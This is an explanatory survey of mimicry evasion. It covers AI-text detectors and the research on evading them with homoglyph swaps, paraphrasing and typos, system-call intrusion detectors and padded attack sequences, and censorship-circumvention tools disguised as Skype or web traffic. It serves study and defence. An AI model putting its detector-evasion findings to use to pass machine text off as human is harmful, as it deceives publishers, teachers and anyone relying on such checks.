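# Evading detectors by imitation, and where it fails when the data shift

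## How detectors decide, and what it means to imitate the genuine

Automated detectors sort items into genuine and suspect. A publisher's detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text, a network monitor looks for intruders in ordinary traffic, a website tries to tell human visitors from scripts, and antivirus software checks programs before they run. Each detector has opponents who want it to accept suspect items. One of their methods is mimicry evasion, in which they try to pass a detector by imitating features of the genuine items it accepts.

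The term "mimicry attack" comes from intrusion-detection research of the early 2000s, and writers on machine learning have since broadened it. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) describes a mimicry attack as a change to an item's features that misleads a trained model into classifying it as benign, which would cover almost any evasion. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) defines mimicry more narrowly. An evader can make whatever changes lower the detector's suspicion score fastest, or can lower the score while also steering the item towards the region where known legitimate samples cluster. The paper counts only the steering as mimicry. Steering requires more changes to the item but improves the odds of passing.

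An evader can also get past a detector without imitating human writing, by corrupting the detector's input. One way is to swap Latin letters for look-alikes from another alphabet. A human reader sees the same words, but the software receives unfamiliar character codes. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that simply converting the look-alikes back before scoring removed nearly all of the effect.

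An evader can also move an item out-of-distribution, into a region that the detector's training data hardly covered. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, tried both this and imitation on AI-text detectors already trained on known evasions. Some kinds of text that moved away from the training data often passed as human, while text that imitated the human examples in that data almost never did.

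### From score to verdict

A detector starts from cues, which are kinds of evidence such as word choice, timing or a device's time zone. It uses them to compute a score, also called the detector statistic, and compares that score with a threshold. The table shows scores from an imaginary AI-text detector, where a higher score means the text is more machine-like.

| | Scores | Flagged at threshold 0.50 | Flagged at threshold 0.75 |
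|---|---|---|---|
| Five machine-made texts | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Five human texts | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector accepts one machine-made text, the one that scored 0.35. Its fool rate (also called the miss rate or false-negative rate) is the share of machine-made items that it accepts as genuine, here 0.20. It also flags the human text that scored 0.70, so its false-positive rate, the share of genuine items that it flags, is 0.20 too. At a threshold of 0.75, it accepts that human text but also a second machine-made text, so the false-positive rate drops to 0 and the fool rate rises to 0.40.

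AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that the detector scores a random suspect item above a random genuine one. It measures the ranking without any threshold, and 0.5 is guessing while 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, five machine-made and five human texts make 25 pairs with one of each. If the machine-made text scores higher in 22 of them, the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88.

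A detector with a good AUROC can still be unfit for use. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* that false accusations do the most harm, so they report how much machine text a detector catches at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. They found that AUROC was often uncorrelated with this detection rate when the false-positive rate was below 1%.

A false-positive rate also holds only for the population that supplied the genuine items. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) ran a detector at a threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate, and it flagged 40% of formal student essays by native English writers. At a stricter threshold, which still caught 90% of AI text from a familiar domain, it flagged 5.5% of the essays. Creanga and Dinu report a worse trade-off on academic abstracts. Their detector flagged 76.3% of human-written abstracts at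 its default threshold, and at a threshold that flagged none of them, it caught only 1.2% of machine text. Both figures warrant some caution because the same paper reports an AUROC of 1.000 on academic abstracts, and a perfect ranking would allow a threshold with no errors.

### Perplexity

Many AI-text detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, given the words before it, and perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number for how surprising the text is to the model. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, give the standard formula:

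$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \cdots + \ln p_n}{n}\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens, the words or word pieces that language models process, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives them, each based on the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the four words of "The dog barked loudly" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, which average 1.39, and exp(1.39) is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely words at every step. If "loudly" is replaced with "politely", which has a probability of 1/64, the perplexity doubles to 8.

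Language models generate text by picking probable words, so their output tends to have low perplexity. In the benchmark by Baidya and colleagues, median perplexity measured with the small GPT-2 model was 44.3 for human answers and 11.4 for ChatGPT's. On a second set of questions, with answers from the model Mistral-7B, the medians were 40.4 and 18.0. Perplexity alone reached AUROCs of about 0.89 to 0.93. But the gap varies a lot with the material. In another collection, Creanga and Dinu measured average perplexities of 40.0 for human text and 30.2 for machine text, with a wide spread within both groups.

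### Three families of AI-text detector

A zero-shot detector uses a language model's probabilities and does not train on labelled examples. The simplest version uses perplexity alone, and it fails on odd topics. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "astrophysicist" seldom occur together, so the answer's perplexity was well above the average even for human text. Without the prompt, a perplexity detector cannot tell whether text is surprising because of its topic or because of who wrote it.

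Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for the topic with two closely related language models. It computes the text's log-perplexity under one model, which is the 1.39 of the worked example before the final step. It then computes a cross-perplexity: at each position both models give probabilities for every possible next word, and the detector averages how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. The score is the ratio of the two:

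$$B(s) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(s)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(s)}$$

The denominator estimates how surprising machine-written text on the same material would be. A strange topic raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio stays low if a machine picked the words. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars classified it as machine-made. Some code negates the score, so that higher values indicate machine text, as *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) shows. In the 2024 tests, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT text at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Those tests are old, but the method is still a common baseline, and *SPADE* (2026) runs it with newer pairs of models.

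The ratio is also fairer to formal writers. Smirnov measured how often a score ranks formal human writing as more machine-like than informal human writing, where 0.5 means no bias. The result was 0.675 for a raw probability score and 0.454 for Binoculars.

A supervised detector is a classifier trained on text labelled as human or machine-written. Developers usually start with a general-purpose text encoder such as RoBERTa and train it until its output separates the two labels. Training, not the developer, determines which statistic the detector uses. In the benchmark by Baidya and colleagues, four of the five encoders reached AUROCs of at least 0.994 on test data that resembled their training data.

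Researchers disagree about what such a classifier learns. Smirnov argues that it, too, relies mostly on predictability. A simple linear classifier on an encoder with no detector training reached an AUROC of 0.752 on text from unfamiliar generators, compared with 0.831 for the fully trained detector, and whatever training had added beyond predictability carried over poorly to new generators. If Smirnov is right, supervised and zero-shot detectors use much the same signal and share a weakness.

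The remaining family of detectors uses a style embedding, a vector computed from a text so that texts by one author lie close together whatever their topic. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on Reddit comments by five million people, counting samples that one person wrote at different times as matches and samples by different people as mismatches. The detector in effect treats a language model as another author. To detect a particular model, the user gathers a handful of its texts, computes their vector and compares it with the vector of the suspect texts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

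Those habits differ from what zero-shot detectors measure. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) tuned language models to evade one zero-shot detector, Fast-DetectGPT. Its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, while a style-embedding detector's fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The style detector had the advantage of 100 examples from the untuned models. However, a control detector that used the same examples but embedded meaning instead of style reached only 0.66, so the examples alone do not explain the result.

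### What a reader notices and what a detector computes

A surface feature is a property that a person would notice, such as slang, typing errors or an informal tone. It may have little to do with the detector statistic. For example, a detector might measure how much sentence length varies, which is one of 22 features in the simplest detectors that Baidya and colleagues built. If a machine-made paragraph has sentences of 12, 14, 13 and 13 words, the standard deviation is 0.7. For a human paragraph with sentences of 5, 24, 9 and 14 words, it is 7.1. Misspelling six words of the machine-made paragraph, changing "very" to "super" and adding "lol" to the second sentence would make a reader think somebody had written it in a hurry, but would raise the standard deviation only to 1.1.

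Trained detectors can be just as insensitive to a change in style. When Baidya and colleagues had a small language model rewrite ChatGPT answers in a more informal register, the average scores from detectors built on BERT and RoBERTa stayed at practically 1.00 out of 1. The researchers claim that this light rewriting never made text harder to detect, but in their own results the AUROC of a detector built on DistilBERT, a smaller encoder, fell from 0.990 to 0.951.

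Some surface changes do affect some of the statistics that detectors use. In the tests by Galat and Rizoiu, a rewriting that combined translation with deliberate imperfections raised the fool rate of a supervised detector by 0.54 to 0.91, depending on the language model that wrote the text, but raised that of Binoculars by only 0.04 to 0.10. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Stumbling Blocks* that a few typing errors alone made some zero-shot detectors perform worse than random guessing, presumably because a misspelt word is improbable.

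### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a detector's training data and the data it is used on. Baidya and colleagues trained one detector on ChatGPT's answers and tested it on a different set of questions with answers from Mistral-7B. Its AUROC was still high, at 0.876, but its accuracy fell to 57%. The detector usually scored machine text above human text, as the AUROC shows. However, the average score for human text had risen to 0.85, so it misclassified most human text as machine-written.

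Data can shift because the world changes, as when companies release new language models or people write about new subjects. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues treat such changes as unavoidable. When genuine and malicious cases both change and the difference builds up over time, the shift is called concept drift. Keeping up with new generators can mean many false alarms. A detector that Smirnov tested had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar generators. The size of a shift also doesn't reliably predict how much it harms detection. In the benchmark by Baidya and colleagues, the two models whose text was closest to ChatGPT's, by one measure of distance, tended to cause the larger losses.

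The evader also changes, deliberately keeping only the changes that help it avoid detection. A new subject, by contrast, may or may not make a detector less accurate.

Finally, the defender can retrain the detector by training it further on examples of known evasions. Galat and Rizoiu measured a fool rate of 0.99 for one kind of rewriting against an ordinary supervised detector and 0.025 against a retrained one. Outsiders may not learn that a commercial detector has changed, and *Who Can You Hide Behind?* (2026), a study of one such detector, names this as a limit on repeating its results. A fool rate therefore applies only to one detector at one date, on one kind of data.

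Judging a case of mimicry evasion requires knowing not only that rate but also what the evader imitated, what the detector measured, how the imitation still differed from genuine examples, and what changed once the data or the detector shifted.

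## Imitating normal system calls

A program must ask the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program, and each such request is a system call. An intruder who takes over a running program also needs these calls to do more than limited harm to the rest of the machine. In 1996, a group at the University of New Mexico led by Stephanie Forrest proposed a detector that learns the normal pattern of a program's calls and raises an alarm when the pattern changes.

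*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed how an intruder could get past such a detector by arranging harmful calls in an order the detector had learned to accept. Wagner and Soto called this a mimicry attack. Forrest's group had earlier drawn a comparison with the immune system, which tells the body's own cells from foreign ones. The name continues that comparison, since a successful mimic passes as "self". Wagner and Drew Dean had briefly sketched the idea in 2001, and other researchers published similar evasions in 2002.

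### Learning the normal order

Forrest's detector first records a program's system calls while nobody is attacking the program. It stores every stretch of six consecutive calls, known as a window, in a database. It then counts the windows in the program's new calls that are missing from the database, and this count is the detector statistic. For example, an intruder in a mail program might open a file, start listening for network connections and launch a new process in quick succession. Mail programs hardly ever do that, so several windows would be missing from the database.

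Wagner and Soto tested a version called pH, short for "process homeostasis", which also slows a suspicious program by delaying each call. The delay is 2^m time units, where m is the number of unfamiliar windows among the last 128 calls. Two unfamiliar windows delay a call by 4 units, and 20 delay it by more than a million.

### When evasion is possible

The paper describes evasion in terms of two sets. A is the set of all call sequences that the detector accepts without an alarm, and M is the set of all sequences that achieve the intruder's goal. Evasion is possible exactly when at least one sequence belongs to both:

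$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

Both sets are larger than they may seem. M is large because an intruder can put harmless calls between the harmful ones, or swap some calls for others with the same effect. A includes sequences that the program would never produce, because the detector checks only short windows, and a sequence can combine windows from different normal runs.

Suppose a small server makes only five kinds of system call: open, read, write, send and close. During training it performs two tasks, and the detector uses windows of two calls. The table also lists the windows of three calls that a stricter detector would store.

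| Normal run | Windows of two | Windows of three |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a file to a visitor: open, read, send, close | open–read, read–send, send–close | open–read–send, read–send–close |
| Logging a visitor's message: read, write, send | read–write, write–send | read–write–send |

An intruder takes over the server at the start of a run and wants to open the password file and write to it. If "write" comes directly after "open", the detector raises an alarm, because the pair open–write is not in its database. If the intruder adds a harmless "read" in between, the detector accepts the sequence, because open–read and read–write are both in the database, even though the server never made those three calls in a row during training.

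None of the normal pairs ends in "open", so an intruder who needs to open a file after writing to another one cannot do so unnoticed, however many harmless calls he adds, and A and M do not overlap for that goal.

With windows of three, the detector would catch the padded sequence, because open–read–write is not in its database. But unlike the looser detector, it would also flag a genuine visitor whose unusual request made the server open a file, read it, write a log entry and send a reply.

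Real databases are too large to check by hand, so Wagner and Soto turned each set into a finite-state machine, which specifies the calls that may follow each recent history of calls. A standard algorithm then searches for a sequence of calls that both machines allow. The detector's machine typically had a few thousand states and the intruder's about half a dozen, and the search took less than a second. A defender can run the same search to check whether a detector is vulnerable to a particular attack.

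### The test on a file server

Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file-transfer server during two days of large downloads. They then picked a published attack on that server, more or less at random, and confirmed that pH detected the original version. Their first search found no way to disguise the attack, because it needed three calls that could not appear in any sequence pH accepted, and padding could not change that.

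The researchers then changed the intruder's goal to adding a secret administrator account. Two of the three calls had served only to give the intruder an interactive command line, and the attack could easily do without the third. This time the search found a sequence with no unfamiliar windows. Only eight of its more than 130 calls belong to the attack. Once the software was ready, finding the sequence took a few hours.

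Because the sequence caused no mismatches, a lower alarm threshold would not have caught it. The researchers confirmed this by running the sequence through stide, a related detector with stricter matching. But they never built the disguised attack or ran it against a protected machine. They also tested only one attack on one server program, and they did not measure how well an intruder could guess the contents of the target's database. They expected guessing to be easy, since machines with the same software and settings should produce similar databases. They concluded that the experiment showed that a risk exists, but not how large it is.

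### What the detector ignored

pH recorded which calls a program made and in what order. It ignored their arguments, which are the details of a request, such as which file to open and whether to read or change it. A request to read a shared library therefore looked the same as a request to change the password file. It also ignored return values, which tell a program whether a call worked. A call that failed and did nothing still counted as a normal call, so almost any call could serve as padding. Finally, pH did not record where in the program a call came from.

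The disguised attack therefore matched normal behaviour in the order of its calls but in almost nothing else. Order was easy to fake because the extra calls did not interfere with the intruder's goal. Imitation succeeds when a detector watches one cue that the evader can set freely without giving up the goal. The original attack failed the first search because its goal depended on calls that the server's normal behaviour did not include. Malware similarly depends on its conserved features and stops working without them.

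Wagner and Soto advised designers to monitor system call arguments and failed calls and to keep the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible.

### Stricter windows and their false alarms

Using longer windows is the obvious way to make the database more precise. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, measured the drawbacks. They compared two ways of matching windows, using records of a server program that translates internet names into addresses, with 21 days for training and 12 for testing. The "full sequence" method accepts a window only if the whole window is in the database. The "lookahead pairs" method, which pH uses, compares the latest call with each earlier position separately, so it also accepts some windows whose parts come from different normal windows.

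| Window length | False alarms per day, full sequences | False alarms per day, lookahead pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.07 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 34.24 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 1,534 | 7.11 |

With windows of 32 calls, the full-sequence method produces more than one false alarm a minute, too many for any administrator to follow up. Lookahead pairs produce far fewer, but only because they accept many more windows. With windows of six calls, the full-sequence database for this server allowed 958 different windows, while lookahead pairs allowed about 9.4 million. The larger set gives an intruder more to choose from, and Inoue and Somayaji concede that lookahead pairs, which they prefer, are more open to mimicry.

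As a compromise, they suggest keeping a long window but comparing only some randomly chosen positions in it. With ten positions out of 32, false alarms fell to about 16 a day for full sequences and about 3 for lookahead pairs. An intruder who did not know the positions would plausibly have to imitate the whole window, but the researchers tested the method on an ordinary attack, not on one that imitated normal calls. They also point out that neither full sequences nor lookahead pairs can catch an intruder who copies a complete normal run and changes only the arguments.

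### Checking arguments

Detectors that check arguments address this gap. In the small server example, the intruder opens the password file, whereas the server normally opens only the files it sends to visitors. A detector could sort the "open" calls into groups with similar file names and learn which group usually follows which. The password file would fit none of the groups, even if the intruder's calls came in a normal order.

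Mutz, Robertson and colleagues (2007) combined system call arguments with the place in the program that made the call. They report that their detector catches attacks that modify data, which a detector cannot find from the sequence of calls alone. *Selecting and Improving System Call Models for Anomaly Detection* (Frossi, Maggi and colleagues, 2009) also covers both sequences and arguments. It combines deterministic models, which either allow or reject a call, with models that assign probabilities.

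Using probabilities can also cause false alarms. Suppose a detector multiplies the probabilities of successive calls, and each normal call has a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.35 after 10 calls and 0.005 after 50. With a fixed threshold, any normal program that runs long enough will trigger an alarm, so the detector has to correct for the length of the run.

### Checking where a call comes from

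The small server has two pieces of code that make a "read" call, one for sending files and one for logging messages. The padded attack worked because the detector treated them as the same call. The attack followed the file-sending sequence as far as "read", then continued with the logging sequence. If the detector records which piece of code made each call, the two reads become different events and there is no longer a route from "open" to "write", even with windows of only two calls.

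Gao, Reiter and Song tested this idea on four server programs in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*. Besides the calls, their detectors could check the program counter, which shows the point in the code that made the call, and the return addresses, which show the chain of functions that led there. They also varied how much history a detector used. For each combination, they searched for the shortest sequence of calls that would add a secret administrator account without being detected, the same goal as in the 2002 experiment.

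Evasion was harder when the detector used more information. On one version of the Apache web server, a detector that checked return addresses and tracked one previous call still accepted an attack of 28 calls. When it tracked two or more, the search found no attack that would pass. The search assumed that an intruder could forge the addresses, so this result does not depend on forgery being difficult.

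Gao and colleagues also showed that intruders can forge return addresses, a possibility that earlier work had largely discounted. Their attacks on a small demonstration program evaded several detectors, including one written by the inventors of return-address checking. The check still makes an intruder's task harder, because the attack has to carry all the forged addresses. These took up several kilobytes in some tests, and a software flaw often gives an intruder little space. The researchers suggest randomizing the program's addresses so that the intruder does not know which ones to forge, although an intruder who can read the program's memory could still find them.

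Return-address checks slowed execution moderately. With them switched on, a large standard computing job took 84.9 seconds instead of 80.2, an increase of just under 6%. Their effect on false alarms is unknown, because Gao and colleagues assumed that the training data contained all of a program's normal behaviour. That assumption is generous, because a detector that distinguishes more situations needs training data that covers more of them. The results for longer windows show how quickly false alarms can grow when the training data are incomplete.

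### When the program changes

Even complete training data become outdated when the program changes. A software update can add calls that the detector has never recorded, which causes false alarms. It can also remove behaviour from the program that stays in the database, so an intruder can still imitate that behaviour. Locasto, Cretu and colleagues examined this form of distribution shift in *Post–Patch Retraining for Host–Based Anomaly Detection*.

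An administrator can retrain the detector from scratch after every update, but this may take hours or days, during which the program either stays offline or runs without a reliable detector. The alternative, a detector that keeps learning while in use, also helps against concept drift, but a patient intruder can exploit it by introducing unusual behaviour gradually enough that the detector learns to treat it as normal. He then no longer needs to imitate what the program did before.

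Locasto and colleagues propose changing only the parts of the database that an update affects. To see whether this was realistic, they examined 11 security updates, most of which were small. One for the Firefox browser had 22 lines and changed the program's flow in eight places. The largest, for the file-sharing program Samba, had 386 lines and changed the flow in 99 places and the handling of data in 39. They counted these changes by reading the code and did not run the updated programs. They had not yet built the tool that would adjust a detector automatically.

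## Disguising network traffic as another protocol

A protocol is a set of rules that programs follow to exchange data over a network. Web browsing, email and video calls each have their own protocols, and network equipment can often tell them apart even when it cannot read the encrypted content. Some governments use such equipment to find and block software that circumvents their censorship. Developers of this software have therefore tried to make its traffic look like that of a permitted protocol.

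The detector here is a state censor, and the evader is often somebody who wants to read a blocked website. The technical question is how much of the genuine traffic an imitation has to reproduce. The intruder who evaded pH had to match only the order of system calls, but a censor can examine packet sizes, timing, replies to errors and connections to other computers.

### Three disguises

Many circumvention tools connect to Tor, a network that hides whom its users communicate with by passing their traffic through several volunteers' computers. Censors block the public addresses of these computers, so Tor also has unlisted entry points, called bridges. *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) describes how censors learned to find the bridges too. In 2011, Chinese censors could identify a new bridge in less than ten minutes by active probing, or connecting to a suspected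 address and checking how it responds. That year, Iran blocked all Tor traffic for several weeks after its censors noticed that Tor used different numbers to set up encryption than ordinary secure connections do.

Three systems from 2012 were meant to hide circumvention traffic by imitating other protocols. SkypeMorph makes the connection to a bridge look like a Skype video call. The user's computer and the bridge log in to the real Skype, exchange addresses and encryption keys there, and start a call that the bridge never answers. They then close Skype and send Tor data in packets with the sizes and timing of a video call. StegoTorus splits Tor data across several connections and hides it in imitated Skype traffic, or in web requests and the files that a web server returns.

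CensorSpoofer works without Tor. The user requests a web page through a channel such as email. The server returns the page disguised as an internet phone call and gives an uninvolved computer's address as the sender's, so the censor never sees the server's real address.

All three systems imitate popular services because a censor may hesitate to block something that many people and businesses need. Imitating an obscure protocol would be useless, since the censor could block the protocol and its imitations together.

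### What a full imitation includes

Houmansadr and colleagues call these systems parrots and argue that the whole approach is flawed. They list twelve requirements for a convincing imitation, and the table gives an example for nine of them.

| What has to match | Example from genuine traffic |
|---|---|
| Accompanying connections | A Skype call has a control connection alongside the video |
| Links between connections | Lost video packets cause activity on the control connection |
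| Reactions to errors | A web server answers a malformed request with an error message |
| Reactions to the network | A video program lowers its quality when the network is congested |
| Format of the content | A PDF file contains a table with the positions of its parts |
| Packet sizes and timing | Skype voice packets have about 150 bytes, video packets about 1,380 |
| User behaviour | A typical user makes only a few calls at a time |
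| Location | Users in mainland China have a special version of Skype |
| Quirks of the software | Different versions of a web server have different bugs |

An imitation should also follow the protocol's specification, trigger the same additional traffic as the real program, and match the behavior of a single operating system. These details must be consistent with one another. For example, a server that reacts to some errors like Microsoft's web server and to others like Apache matches no real program.

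The censor has the easier task, since one reliable discrepancy is enough to recognise an imitation. If a developer had a 90% chance of getting each of the twelve requirements right, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.9¹², or 28%. Real requirements are not independent, and few censors would check all twelve, but a developer doesn't know which ones they will check. In the terms Wagner and Soto used for system calls, every additional check shrinks the set of behaviour the detector accepts.

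### What censors can test

How much a censor can check depends on its resources. Houmansadr and colleagues distinguish a local censor, who controls perhaps one router or Wi-Fi access point, from two kinds of state censor. One watches a great deal of traffic but can examine only short pieces of it as they pass, while the other can store everything and analyse it later. A censor can test passively by watching traffic, actively by disturbing a connection in progress, or by sending probes of its own.

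The systems' designers had worried mostly about large-scale statistical analysis. Their imitations of Skype reproduced its packet sizes and timing but failed tests that require far fewer resources. SkypeMorph passed three of seven passive checks for Skype traffic, and StegoTorus passed one. Even the weakest censor could run most of the checks they failed.

A genuine Skype call keeps a control connection open alongside the one that carries the video. SkypeMorph and StegoTorus had no such connection, so a censor could recognise them just by watching. The researchers then considered hypothetical improved versions that would open a fake control connection and send meaningless data over it, and inferred from the design how these would react to two tests. When the researchers dropped a few video packets from a genuine call, traffic on the control connection immediately jumped. Traffic on a fake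 control connection would not change, because its data has no relation to the call. This test only briefly lowers the quality of a genuine call. A censor could also close the control connection, which ends a genuine call at once but would leave the imitation running. Because this second test cuts off real callers, it suits only connections that already look suspicious.

StegoTorus replayed recorded responses instead of running a real web server. The researchers sent it nine kinds of request, and it did not respond to six of them, including one with an invented command. When they asked for a page that did not exist, it reported success, whereas a real server would have returned a "not found" error. Anyone who knows a suspected server's address can send the same requests.

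CensorSpoofer's traffic seems to come from a computer that is taking part in a phone call. A censor can check by calling that computer. Common programs for such calls reply to any call, even one for an unknown user, with a status such as "ringing" or "busy". The computer whose address CensorSpoofer borrowed sends nothing, and CensorSpoofer cannot reply in its place because it never receives the call. CensorSpoofer could borrow only addresses where a real phone program is running, but a test of 10,000 random addresses found none, although CensorSpoofer's own selection method would have accepted 12.1% of them.

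### Whether a partial imitation stands out more

Houmansadr and colleagues conclude that "partial imitation is worse than no imitation at all". They argue that recognising ordinary Tor traffic takes a fairly sophisticated analysis of many connections, while a short look at a single connection is enough to recognise SkypeMorph. Someone using SkypeMorph may therefore be in more danger than someone using plain Tor.

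For example, in an imaginary network of a million connections, 50,000 carry encrypted data that the censor cannot identify, and 20,000 have the packet sizes of a Skype call, each with a control connection. An undisguised Tor user's connection might be one of the 50,000. If the same user copied Skype's packet sizes but not its control connection, theirs would be the only connection in the million with that combination. But if another popular program also sent packets of those sizes without a control connection, the disguised user would again be hard to find.

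The claim therefore depends on how rare the combination is in genuine traffic, which the researchers did not measure. They also did not run the same tests on plain Tor. Their own account of Iran's censorship weakens the comparison, because Iran's censors had recognised plain Tor by a detail of its encryption, without analysing many connections.

Wang, Dyer and colleagues (2015) supplied some of the missing measurements in *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*. They ran detection tests on recordings of about 14 million connections on a university's network, all of which they treated as genuine. They also examined StegoTorus and tools that Tor users had at the time. Obfsproxy turns Tor data into random-looking bytes and imitates no particular protocol. FTE (format-transforming encryption) makes the data fit the format of a web request. Meek sends the data through real encrypted web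 connections to Google's or Amazon's cloud services.

| Tool | What the test examined | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| StegoTorus | Format of PDF files | up to 37% |
| StegoTorus | Server's replies to unusual requests | 0.03% |
| Obfsproxy | Randomness and length of the first packet's data | 0.2% |
| FTE | Randomness and length of the requested web address | 0.003% |
| Meek | Several traffic features, combined in a decision tree | 0.006% to 0.02% |

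The tests for obfsproxy and FTE caught every disguised connection, and the one for meek caught 98%. The researchers had generated these connections themselves.

FTE imitates one part of web traffic, and the test for detecting it caused nearly 70 times fewer false alarms than the test for obfsproxy, which imitates nothing. This supports the claim that a partial imitation can stand out more than no imitation. However, obfsproxy is also a disguise, so the comparison does not cover plain Tor. FTE's weakness was easy to repair, because the test relied on web addresses of one fixed length. According to a summary by Lantern, which develops circumvention software, testing for length alone wrongly flagged about 15% of web requests, while testing for both length and randomness wrongly flagged 264 out of roughly 10 million.

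### Whether a censor would use the tests

The PDF check seemed strong in 2013. StegoTorus's files lacked the internal table that every valid PDF contains, and a censor could notice this without opening the file. But real networks carry many incomplete and malformed PDFs. Lantern gives a top false-positive rate of 43% from 10,847 PDF transfers, even higher than the rate in the paper's introduction. A censor who blocked every connection that failed the check would interrupt a lot of ordinary business. The test of server replies held up much better, matching only 3 of 9,320 popular websites.

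Even a false-positive rate of 0.2% may be too high for a censor who blocks automatically. Among 14 million genuine connections, it would produce 28,000 false alarms, which would far outnumber the correct ones because circumvention traffic is rare. But a censor can still use a passive test to choose which addresses to probe, as China's firewall already did. Wang and colleagues expect that probing could reduce the false-positive rate to practically zero.

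These false-positive rates come from one university. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Winter (2015) pointed out that one of the recordings dated from 2010 and that a country's traffic would include more file sharing, as well as local websites and applications that might never appear in an American campus's traffic. Dyer (2015), one of the paper's authors, confirmed the age of the recordings and cited their size, more than a terabyte. However large the sample, it covers only campus traffic, and the distribution shift to a whole country could raise or lower the rates.

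The tests also apply only to particular versions of the tools. Wang and colleagues concede that new tools could easily defeat the tests, and expect the advantage to go to whichever side can adapt to the other. The evidence available in 2015 suggested that censors were not yet blocking these tools by inspecting traffic, so even a flawed disguise had some value.

### Running the real application

Houmansadr and colleagues recommend running the genuine program and hiding data inside what it sends. FreeWave, for example, turns web data into sound, as a telephone modem does, and plays the sound over a real Skype call. Skype itself produces the control connection, error messages and bugs.

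Geddes, Schuchard and Hopper (2013), in *Cover Your ACKs*, show that a call carrying data in place of conversation still differs from a real one. Skype uses longer packets when there is more sound to encode, and human speech varies more than a modem's steady signal. They compared a rebuilt version of FreeWave's modem with 44 speech recordings in five languages. The modem call's shortest, longest and average packet lengths were within the range for speech, but the standard deviation of its packet lengths was 2.0 to 2.5 times lower than that of any recording.

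A simplified example shows how the averages can hide this. Ten packets of speech might consist of five with 60 bytes and five with 140, while ten modem packets consist of one with 60, eight with 100 and one with 140. The minimum, average and maximum are the same, but the standard deviation is 40 for speech and 18 for the modem. In the experiment, the difference appeared within about five seconds of a call, and measuring it takes so little computation that a censor could monitor calls on a large scale. But the recordings contained only telephone speech, so the experiment did not test how often music or a silent line would cause a false alarm.

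The pattern of calls can also differ. Only about 5% of Skype video calls last more than an hour, but a Tor user may stay connected all day. A bridge also serves many people at once. At one point China had about 120 daily users for every available bridge, and a Skype account with that many callers would look odd however accurately each call was imitated.

A censor may be able to disrupt a hidden transfer without detecting it. People can follow a conversation when some packets go missing, but a file with missing parts is often useless. Geddes and colleagues found that a censor could drop or repeat selected packets in ways that callers would hardly notice but that stalled SkypeMorph's transfers. CensorSpoofer's server cannot detect which packets were lost, so it has to send extra data in advance, and would need to send 50% more to withstand losses of up to 20%.

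A tool that hides its traffic inside a real application can also be exposed when the developer updates that application. FreeWave's design relied on Skype routing calls through other users' computers, which would hide the address of FreeWave's server. Skype later changed its software to try a direct connection first, so a censor could call the server's published Skype name and see which address Skype tried to contact.

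Other changes have helped the evaders. Lantern's *Protocol mimicry*, a collection of research findings, reports that Skype for Web gives hidden data and real conversations nearly identical packet sizes, which would defeat a test based on packet length. A classifier that used timing still detected the hidden data, with an AUROC of 0.981. Voiceover's developers no longer had to imitate Skype itself, but they did have to imitate its users. Their 2023 system learned the rhythm of conversation from about 400 hours of telephone calls and sent data only when a speaker might plausibly be talking, and the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.682.

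Real software can also help a disguise withstand probing. ShadowTLS opens each connection with a genuine exchange with a well-known website, then a relay takes over. According to Lantern's summary, researchers found that the relay silently ignored certain invalid data, whereas nearly all secure web servers return an error. They scanned 30 million servers and found about 15,000 that behaved like relays, including all four they had set up as a check. An updated version of ShadowTLS forwards any data it does not recognise to the real website, so a censor who sends a probe gets the website's own reply.

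### Checking who connects to what

Some detectors examine single connections and also how each computer on a network uses the services around it. In *IDSMorph*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built one that looks for attacks on an organisation's network, not for censorship circumvention. It ignores packet contents and uses only packet size, timing and direction, and records of which computers use which services.

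IDSMorph groups connections by service and converts each connection into a vector. Within a group, it treats the largest cluster of similar vectors as normal and measures how far each connection lies from the cluster's centre. It makes similar comparisons across related services and between the computers that use them, and raises an alarm if any distance is too large. For example, an infected computer might send stolen files in packets that look like web searches. People who search usually open some of the results, so a computer that searched all day without visiting another site would still look abnormal.

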